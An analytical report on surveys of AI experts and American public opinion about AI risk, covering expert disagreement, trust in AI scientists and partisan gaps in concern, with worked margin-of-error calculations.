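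The experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public. Among experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. But 56% of experts worried that the government would regulate AI too little, as did a similar share of the public, and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

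Experts can be optimistic about AI overall and still expect disasters, so Pew's results don't show that they think AI is safe. In LEAP's survey, experts put the chance of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion at 62%, compared with 35% among the general public.

Most of the experts Pew surveyed were optimistic about AI's effect on the country, but that majority depended on how many of them were men. Of the men, 63% expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of the women. If half the experts had been women, and men and women had each answered as they did, the overall figure would have been 49.5%. Answers also varied by employer, with 60% of experts at universities having little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

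Other surveys define "AI expert" differently. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter were therefore computer scientists. This mix is reasonable for forecasting AI's effects on society, but Walter could fairly object if a newspaper presented the results as the view of the people who build AI.

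Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a more worried group and describes its typical participant as a junior AI professional. Three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI notes that such views are fairly common in the AI safety community.

The term "AI expert" can also include people who don't work on AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in the pursuit of American leadership. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035 and found that they disagreed on almost everything except that governance was failing. These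 experts know about war and diplomacy, which could matter a great deal to AI's effects on the world, but most would not know how a language model works.

### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tried to explain why people in the same profession give such different estimates of existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew various ideas from machine learning and AI safety.

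The answers fell into two clusters: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who thought future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. In the second, people who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. The clusters show which opinions go together, but they do not show that experts split into two camps with few people in between.

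In the survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Some must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible. An engineer may think people exaggerate the danger of a bridge collapsing and still want bridge designers to worry about it. The 78% figure therefore doesn't measure how many experts think a catastrophe is likely.

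Field also found that many respondents did not know the arguments for concern. One of these arguments rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the idea, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

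People who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much of the scepticism about the risks comes from unfamiliarity with safety research.

There is little evidence that sceptics doubt the risks because they don't know the arguments. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field gave each respondent a short passage to read, some of which argued for concern, their opinions barely changed. A few pages may be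 too little to change a professional's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance explains scepticism.

The safety researchers differed most from the other groups. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But only seven of them seem to have answered, since all nine averages that Field reports for this group are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also been through the same fellowship in Cambridge.

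It is hard for an outsider to decide whether to believe AI safety researchers or other AI researchers about the risks. Safety researchers have studied the risks most closely, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Other AI researchers didn't choose their field for that reason, but most have never studied the risks. Two people can therefore have sensible reasons for counting different groups as the experts.

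### Forecasts or values

Experts might also disagree because they want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined this using 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They had language models break down each guest's argument about AI into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. The models sorted the premises into five types: claims about what is true now, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and value judgments.

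The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. For each of these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two sides settled all the others.

Causal claims accounted for 40.1% of the roots and forecasts for 25.7%. Claims about present facts made up 19.0%, about half their share of the arguments, and value judgments only 11.1%. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but their estimates of the risk are almost as far apart as possible. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems protecting people from bad ones much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks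 humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, and a host chose them partly because they are interesting to listen to. Language models made all the judgments. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they were checking whether the models had summarised the speakers properly, not whether they had classified the disagreements correctly.

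The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 domain experts and general forecasters who disagreed about the danger of AI. According to Koçak and colleagues, the participants hardly converged after months on the question, and they too differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

Values may still contribute to these disagreements. If cultural cognition is at work, someone who dislikes regulation would sincerely find it implausible that AI could escape control, rather than say they prefer freedom to survival. In the podcast study, this would count as a causal disagreement. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their premises, so the experts could still have come to their forecasts through their politics. The finding does show what experts argue about, which is useful to anyone hoping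 to settle the argument with evidence. Koçak and colleagues also warn that disputes now about forecasts could become disputes about identity.

### What signing a statement shows

Public statements by experts often get more attention than surveys, but they are not evidence of a consensus. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls for making that risk a global priority but gives no probability. A researcher who put the risk at 1% could sign it, since even a 1% chance of human extinction is worth a great deal of effort to avoid. Many prominent researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, showed that they take the risk seriously by signing. We can't infer from the signatures what share of all researchers do, because nobody knows how many read the statement and declined to sign.

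The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. The companies employ many more people than signed.

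A statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 goes further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Signatories endorse this policy, but they could have very different estimates of the risk.

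Under the 2025 statement, disagreement among scientists would keep the ban in place, whereas opponents of climate policy have cited such disagreement as a reason for governments to wait. A government that adopted the condition would have to decide how much agreement is "broad" and whose agreement counts. The surveys of AI experts show that these decisions could strongly affect whether the condition is met.

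### Compared with climate science

Surveys of AI experts show far less agreement about the risk of extinction than there is among climate scientists about the cause of global warming. Studies usually find that 97% or more of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, and agreement tends to be highest among those who publish most on the subject.

Climate scientists agree more about whether humans are warming the planet than AI experts do about whether AI will cause human extinction, partly because these are different kinds of claim. Warming is already happening, and scientists have decades of measurements to test their conclusion against. Human extinction from AI is a forecast about an event with no precedent, caused by systems that mostly do not exist yet. Climate scientists also disagree more when they predict how much damage warming will do by the end of the century.

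The results also take different forms. Climate studies report the share of scientists who accept a claim, while the main AI surveys ask each expert for a probability. A hurried reader could easily mistake a median of 5% for the share of experts who believe in the danger. And if half the experts put the risk at 10% or more, the other half may still think there is some risk.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks they see and how best to address them, and predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Until someone runs such a survey, the evidence supports little more than the following claims, in which "majority view" means the view of a majority of respondents.

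| Claim about expert opinion | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Majority view | 78% agreed (Field) |
| AI will probably not cause extinction or permanent disempowerment | Majority view in 2023 | Median probability of 5–10% (Grace and colleagues) |
| The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is at least 5% | Majority view in 2023 | Same survey |
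| The chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is at least 10% | Split in 2023 | 38–51%, depending on wording (same survey) |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | Split | 43% agreed (Field) |
| AI will probably cause a disaster killing 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050 | Majority view | Median probability of 62% (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Frontier AI development should slow or stop | Majority view in one 2026 survey | More than half (Sandle) |
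| Superintelligence can be built safely and controllably | Unmeasured | Signatures on the 2025 statement give no share of experts |

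## Which AI experts the public trusts and what it thinks they believe

Evidence on whether politics shapes trust in AI experts is mixed. Liberal and conservative Americans differ much less in how they rate AI scientists than in how they rate climate scientists. But when a survey asked specifically about university scientists, Democrats trusted them far more than Republicans did. There is almost no evidence on whether politics shapes what people think most AI experts believe about a risk, and there seems to be no published survey that reports those perceptions by party.

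### How Americans rate AI scientists

The best evidence on trust comes from *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which researchers connected with the Annenberg Public Policy Center published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Members of a national panel of American adults rated climate scientists in November 2023, then AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and again in February 2025. Each round had between 1,500 and 1,750 respondents.

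Panel members answered 13 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers grouped the questions into credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction and benefit. Credibility includes whether scientists are competent and trustworthy, and prudence includes whether their work has unintended consequences.

AI scientists had the worst overall ratings of the three groups. Their lowest score was for unintended consequences, at 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.85 for scientists in general and 2.99 for climate scientists. The Annenberg team attributes the poor overall rating to this part of prudence, but its figures suggest that trust matters about as much. AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness in 2025, 0.59 below scientists in general, compared with a gap of 0.52 on unintended consequences. They were only 0.26 behind on competence, and Americans seem fairly confident in their expertise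 but much less confident in their trustworthiness.

The team then tested how well they could predict a person's ratings from ideology alone, and from ideology and choice of news outlets together.

| Group rated | Gap between liberals and conservatives (5-point scale) | Variation explained by ideology | Variation explained by ideology and media use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists, 2023 | 1.32 | 31% | 49% |
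| Scientists in general, 2025 | 0.85 | 17% | 38% |
| AI scientists, 2024 | 0.48 | 7% | 17% |
| AI scientists, 2025 | 0.28 | 2% | 7% |

Liberals gave all three groups higher ratings than conservatives did, but people's politics barely predicted how they rated AI scientists in 2025. With ideology and other news habits held constant, each extra unit of exposure to Fox News was associated with a rating 0.13 points lower for climate scientists. For AI scientists in 2025, the figure was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. Ideology also helped predict whether people supported federal funding for climate science or for science in general, but not for AI research.

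In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, the study's lead author, Dror Walter, concludes that AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The qualification matters because the last ratings are from February 2025. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. The question was about the technology rather than its scientists, but opinions of the two could easily change together.

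Some of the agreement between liberals and conservatives may also come from people having no opinion. Few Americans have met an AI scientist, and someone with no view may just choose the middle of the scale, which would shrink any gap between the two groups. The average trustworthiness score was almost exactly in the middle. But a lack of opinions can't explain all of the agreement, because the scores for unintended consequences were well below the middle, so people must have had some opinion about those.

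### Professors and company scientists

The term "AI scientist" is also ambiguous. If Ruth pictures a professor and Walter pictures an engineer at OpenAI, their ratings don't show whether they would disagree about the same person.

An earlier survey in the University of Wisconsin series that Eom and colleagues continued suggests that the partisan gap in trust depends on the institution. In early 2020, Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020) asked 2,700 Americans whom they trusted to keep society's best interest in mind as AI developed. University scientists were trusted at least somewhat by 79.4% of Democrats and 47.8% of Republicans. Distrust of Facebook was nearly equal, at 68.3% of Democrats and 69.1% of Republicans. Trust in most of the other institutions was also similar in both parties. The main exception was the White House, then occupied by Donald Trump, which Republicans trusted far more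 than Democrats did.

Democrats and Republicans were 32 points apart in their trust in university scientists, but nearly equal shares of the same respondents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for democratic society (75.0% of Democrats and 76.3% of Republicans).

This could help explain the small gap in the Annenberg study. If party strongly affects the answers of people who picture a professor but barely affects those of people who picture a company engineer, the average gap would be modest. Nobody seems to have checked, although researchers could easily ask half of a sample about AI scientists at universities and the other half about those at companies.

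The 2020 survey came before ChatGPT, so its figures may be out of date. But the 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of risk and different levels of trust in scientists. A companion report, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026), combined three surveys from autumn 2025, on AI, human gene editing and lab-grown brain tissue, with 7,066 respondents in all. It found that 68.3% of Democrats agreed that scientists act in the best interests of the public, compared with about 35% of Republicans.

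That question was about scientists of every kind, so it can't show how much Republicans trust AI researchers. It does show the distrust a researcher may face when a news story introduces them simply as "a scientist".

Republicans in the survey trusted science more than they trusted scientists. Among them, 54.9% agreed that science is society's best way of producing reliable knowledge, about 20 points more than the share who agreed that scientists act in the public's interest. Only 22.4% of all Americans surveyed thought it immoral to be sceptical of a claim backed by scientific consensus.

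The party gap in trust is fairly new. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites 2024 Pew figures showing that Republicans were 22 percentage points less likely than Democrats to have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Until around the turn of the century, Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did. Since the parties have switched places before, Republicans may not always be the ones who doubt AI researchers.

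### Independent experts and company leaders

People distinguish between independent experts and those who sell AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. The most popular answers included university AI researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. University researchers were popular both with people who wanted companies to keep developing expert-level AI and with people who wanted them to stop or first prove it safe.

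One in five respondents trusted nobody. This was more common among conservatives (29%) and Republican women (31%), but also among people who had never used AI (35%) and people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%). Some of the very concerned would therefore not believe an expert who shared their concern.

Independent scientists also did well in a poll for the Washington AI Network, a forum that brings together government and industry. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted them "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% fully trusted the chief executives of AI companies, and 34% did not trust them at all. The 13% isn't directly comparable with the 54%, because it excludes people who trusted the executives only to some extent.

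In that poll, heavy use of AI divided people more than party did. Americans said they would trust their member of Congress's judgment on AI regulation over that of an AI company's chief executive by 34% to 26%, and the rest were unsure. People who used AI several times a day preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%. They may have come to trust the companies by using their products, or used the products because they already trusted the companies.

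Party also makes little difference to whether people would let AI companies lead on safety standards. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, presented the argument that companies should lead because they understand the technology best. Only 23% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans preferred this to government standards. The question measures trust in company expertise only indirectly, because someone can think that company engineers know the most about AI and still not want companies to set their own standards.

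The public may see employees who criticise their companies differently. The same poll asked about a bill to protect AI workers who report safety problems, and the question included supporters' argument that these workers are often the only people who know about the problems. The bill had the support of 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. This suggests that voters in both parties want such workers to be able to speak, though they would not necessarily all believe someone like Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning.

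### Famous names

Polls about famous people in AI usually ask whether respondents like them, which is a poor guide to whether respondents find them credible as experts. For example, *Tech Titans or Trouble Makers*, an undated market-research poll by EMI Research Solutions, found that 62% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats had a favourable view of Elon Musk. Treating that gap as a measure of trust in AI experts would make the subject seem as partisan as climate change.

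But Musk also runs car and rocket companies and had led the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025), based on a poll taken during a public feud between Musk and Trump, found that 57% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Musk, though Republicans were more positive. Jeff Bezos, whom few people regard as an authority on AI, also had a 21-point party gap in the EMI poll, so these gaps probably have little to do with anyone's knowledge of AI.

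People can also take a warning seriously without trusting the person who gives it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is much less well known. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found that 14% of respondents had a favourable opinion of Altman, 50% had an unfavourable one and 36% were not sure. If that many people have no opinion of Altman, a poll about Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun would mostly find that people hadn't heard of them. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* notes that Americans are generally unable to name any living scientist. That may be why there seem to be no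 published breakdowns by party of trust in Hinton or LeCun.

### What people think the experts believe

Several surveys come close to measuring perceived expert consensus about AI risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed, but those figures show people's own opinions rather than what they think experts believe.

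*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* found in two experiments that messages could change perceived consensus, but only about AI's benefits. Its abstract describes no differences by party.

The Survey Center on American Life (2023) reported that 73% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans thought scientists almost universally agreed that the Earth is warming mainly because of humans. This 35-point partisan gap is about as large as the gaps in trust in scientists from the Wisconsin surveys. AI may not have a similar gap in perceived consensus, because people who distrust scientists may still know what scientists think, and the Annenberg ratings suggest that AI scientists do not yet divide Americans as climate scientists do.

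### Asking Kahan's question about AI

The simplest way to fill the gap would be to put the three-option question from Kahan's 2011 study (agree, disagree or divided) to the public about AI. Expert surveys can supply rough answers for some claims, and a questionnaire could include three with different answers:

- AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most experts agree.
- Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Experts are divided.
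- AI will probably cause human extinction or something equally bad. Most experts disagree.

Using all three claims would help separate bias from ignorance. A person who knows nothing and always answers "divided" will get one right. A person who overestimates the experts' alarm will tend to say experts agree with the third claim and disagree with the second. A person who underestimates it will tend to say they disagree with the first and agree with the second. If identity shapes the answers, the two groups should err in opposite directions. If people just don't know, their mistakes should be scattered, or should lean the same way in both groups because everyone has seen the same headlines.

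The accuracy of the first two answers depends on Field's survey of 111 people, and that of the third depends on the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It would be better to ask a large sample of experts about the same three claims at the same time. The public version should also specify the type of expert. Researchers could randomly assign respondents to a version about university researchers, company researchers or just "AI experts", which would show whether party differences depend on whom people picture.

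People may infer what experts think from their own view of the risk, so a difference between groups would not be enough to show that identity shapes perceived consensus. Suppose that in both parties, 70% of those who see a high risk think most experts do too, compared with 30% of everyone else. If three-quarters of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans saw a high risk, then 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would say that most experts did. The parties would differ by 20 points even though their members reason about experts in the same way.

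At present this explanation could account for only a small gap. The same calculation gives less than one point for the survey by Eom and colleagues, in which almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans saw a high risk. The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's 2026 poll would give about seven points. The 70% and 30% are invented, so these results are only illustrations, but a gap of 20 or 30 points today would need some other explanation. Americans who disagree about climate change usually disagree about both the risk and the experts, which makes the two hard to separate. With AI, researchers can measure perceived consensus while the parties still see similar risks.

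If researchers also compared only people who see the same level of risk, they could hide the effect they are looking for. If Walter dismisses every worried expert as an activist, he may conclude that few real experts are worried, and then that there is little to worry about. His low estimate of the risk would result from how he judged the experts, but matching him with a Democrat who gave the same estimate would treat it as if he had formed it before judging them. Researchers should therefore report the gap with and without this adjustment.

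It should also include a claim that conservatives might like experts to support, such as that popular chatbots favour left-wing opinions. If the gap between groups reversed on that claim, as Kahan's team found on nuclear waste and handguns, that would be stronger evidence that identity shapes beliefs about experts than a gap on extinction alone.

If Democrats and Republicans gave matching answers on all these claims, that would be evidence against identity now shaping what people think experts agree on, provided the sample was large enough to detect a modest difference. With 1,000 people from each party, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points.

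## How party and values relate to views of AI risk

Democrats and Republicans differ by one percentage point on some questions about AI's dangers and by more than 20 on others. The gap depends on what pollsters ask and when, so one poll is not enough to determine whether Americans are divided about AI.

### General concern

The Pew Research Center has the longest run of figures. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. At first, Republicans were more worried than Democrats, by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023 according to Tech Brew (2025).

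By June 2025 the gap between the parties had closed. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The share of Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023, while the share of Republicans had fallen nine points since 2023, from about 59%.

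The national figure barely changed, from 52% in 2023 to 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, because the two parties' movements cancelled out. It was back at 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

Pew changed its wording after the first survey, in 2021, which described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026, footnote). The change probably made little difference, since 37% were more concerned than excited under the old wording and 38% under the new wording a year later. The share rose much more, to 52%, between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

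Pew's question compares people's concern about AI with their excitement, so it doesn't measure how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer but also fears it will kill everyone might answer "equally", while someone who finds chatbots mildly annoying and has no hopes for them might answer "more concerned". Similar answers from Republicans and Democrats therefore don't show that they think AI is equally dangerous.

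Surveys that asked about risk directly also found little difference until recently. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. Travis M. describes, on the reasoning website Clearer Thinking, an October 2025 study that asked Americans about 16 worries. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

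### Fear of extinction

In YouGov's polls, conservatives were three points more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI causing human extinction in 2023, but by 2026 liberals were 17 points more likely to be concerned (61% against 44%). This is better evidence of a change than any comparison between different pollsters, because YouGov asked about the same fear in both years.

Almost all of the change in concern was among liberals. If each side had been reacting against the other, conservatives should have become less concerned, but they barely changed. Liberals may have heard more warnings than conservatives did, or found the same warnings more believable, and the figures fit either explanation.

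When YouGov also asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were. Some respondents were probably thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so this nine-point gap isn't directly comparable to the 17-point gap.

National figures on extinction vary even more than the partisan gaps do, mostly because of wording:

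- In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.
- The same month, 63% told a Politico poll there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
- In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

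Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks it is a real possibility and may well be concerned, but does not think it likely. That person could sincerely give the alarmed answer to the first two questions and the calm answer to the third. So could the typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey, who gave 5% or 10%. A pollster asking what people believe most experts think will therefore get very different answers depending on whether the question uses "possible", "concerned" or "likely".

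Believing that extinction is likely also seems to have little effect on people's politics. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2% thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of those who expect extinction named AI, hardly more than the 6% of all voters. People have little reason to defend their party's line on an issue they rank so low, which may be one reason the parties took so long to diverge.

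### The wider gaps of September 2026

Two polls taken in the second half of September 2026 found much larger differences between the parties than earlier ones had.

In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The 24-point gap between the parties is the largest on any question about the danger itself. It counts only people who chose the strongest answer, so the parties may differ less in whether they see a risk than in how strongly they feel about it. But that can't fully explain the gap, because Eom and colleagues also counted only the top two levels of risk in October 2025 and found the parties less than two points apart.

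For the second poll, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a gap of 22 points. Less than four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found a five-point gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly.

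These results do not necessarily contradict each other. The polls had slightly different answer options, and almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed, while about one in nine YouGov respondents did not. Undecided Republicans probably did not hide a gap in the YouGov poll, since only about 6% of Republicans there gave an answer other than "too quickly" or "about the right pace". AP-NORC also asked specifically about development in the United States, which may have made some people think of China.

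The timing of the polls may matter more. Between the two, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued his public warning, company leaders called for a slowdown, and President Trump argued against one. Republicans may have changed their minds in response to Trump, but showing this would require evidence about party cues as well as the two polls.

People can want AI development to keep its pace without thinking AI is safe. In the Politico poll that Goddard describes, the public was split over whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep America's lead. A Republican who thinks AI might destroy humanity could still oppose a slowdown because China would build the same systems anyway. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 62-year-old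 Republican in Albuquerque who has "all the normal concerns" about AI but says "the speed doesn't really bother me".

When AP-NORC asked about priorities for AI, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm.

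### Telling a gap from chance

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in who was interviewed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives enough detail to check this. Its June and July 2026 survey included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, counting independents who lean towards a party.

Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population. This makes a sample less precise than its size suggests, by a factor known as the design effect. Here it was 1.67. Dividing by it gives the number of equally weighted people who would provide the same precision:

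643 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 385 Democrats and 515 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 308 Republicans.

For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂ and effective sizes n₁ and n₂, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ].

Asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said yes. Putting those numbers in gives

1.96 × √[ 0.8 × 0.2/385 + 0.58 × 0.42/308 ] ≈ 0.068.

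The gap is therefore 22 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 29. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large.

The survey also asked about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years, and 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected it to be negative. By the same formula, this 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The survey did find statistically detectable differences between other groups on the same question.

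| Answer | Groups compared | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% | 22 | ±7 |
| Negative impact on the country | Democrats 41%, Republicans 36% | 5 | ±7 |
| Positive impact on the country | Republicans 22%, Democrats 15% | 7 | ±6 |
| Negative impact on the country | Under 30 47%, 65 and over 30% | 17 | ±11 |
| Negative impact on the country | Non-users of AI 54%, heavy users 29% | 25 | ±10 |

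The margins of error for age and AI use are wider because those groups are smaller. All the margins are approximate, since the design effect for the whole sample may not be right for each group.

The gap in the second row could be zero, but it could also be 12 points, so the row doesn't show that the parties agree. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February for *Americans and AI 2026*, and 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected a negative effect on society. If each party group had about 2,400 people and the design effect was the same, the margin of error for the gap would be about 3.6 points, and a 6-point gap would be too large to attribute to chance. Taking the two surveys together, Democrats were probably a little more pessimistic than Republicans in the first half of 2026.

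People also weren't answering at random. The Annenberg team interviewed most of its respondents twice, about four months apart, and their two answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64. If nobody had a real opinion, the correlation would have been close to zero.

### Questions about regulation

The 22-point gap on regulation is large and real, but it may not reflect views about AI. The question was whether the government has done too little, and in 2026 a Republican president led the government. A Democrat who dislikes that president has a reason to say the government has done too little, whatever the subject.

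Other surveys suggest that answers depend heavily on who is in power. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The parties seem unlikely to have swapped opinions about the technology itself in 18 months.

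Which party has more trust in AI regulation depends on who is regulating. Anderson and Bishop report a March 2025 survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

Republicans and Democrats have less room to differ on whether AI needs rules in general. In September's Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans thought it very or somewhat important for the country to set up guardrails for AI. If Republicans made up a third of respondents, and the remaining 9% were all Republicans, 73% of Republicans would still have thought guardrails important. The same reasoning shows almost nothing about the partisan gap in fear for human survival, because the 27% of respondents who did not express concern could include most Republicans.

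Neither party seems to have a clear advantage with Americans on AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party. In an April Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans when they had to pick one.

### Which harms divide people

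Democrats and Republicans differ more about particular harms than about AI as a whole. In the Annenberg survey, conducted in June and July, Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's likely effect on all six areas respondents were asked about.

| Area | Democrats expecting a negative impact | Republicans expecting a negative impact | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
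| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Education | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's online safety | 66% | 57% | 9 |

The spring wave of the survey covered seven more areas, and Republicans were not more pessimistic than Democrats on any of them either. The parties were closest on medical research, where 57% of each expected AI to do good. Such shared hopes may help explain why the gap on AI's overall impact is only five points. The list of areas included nothing that conservatives might fear more than liberals, such as chatbots with left-wing opinions, so it may exaggerate how much more worried Democrats are in general.

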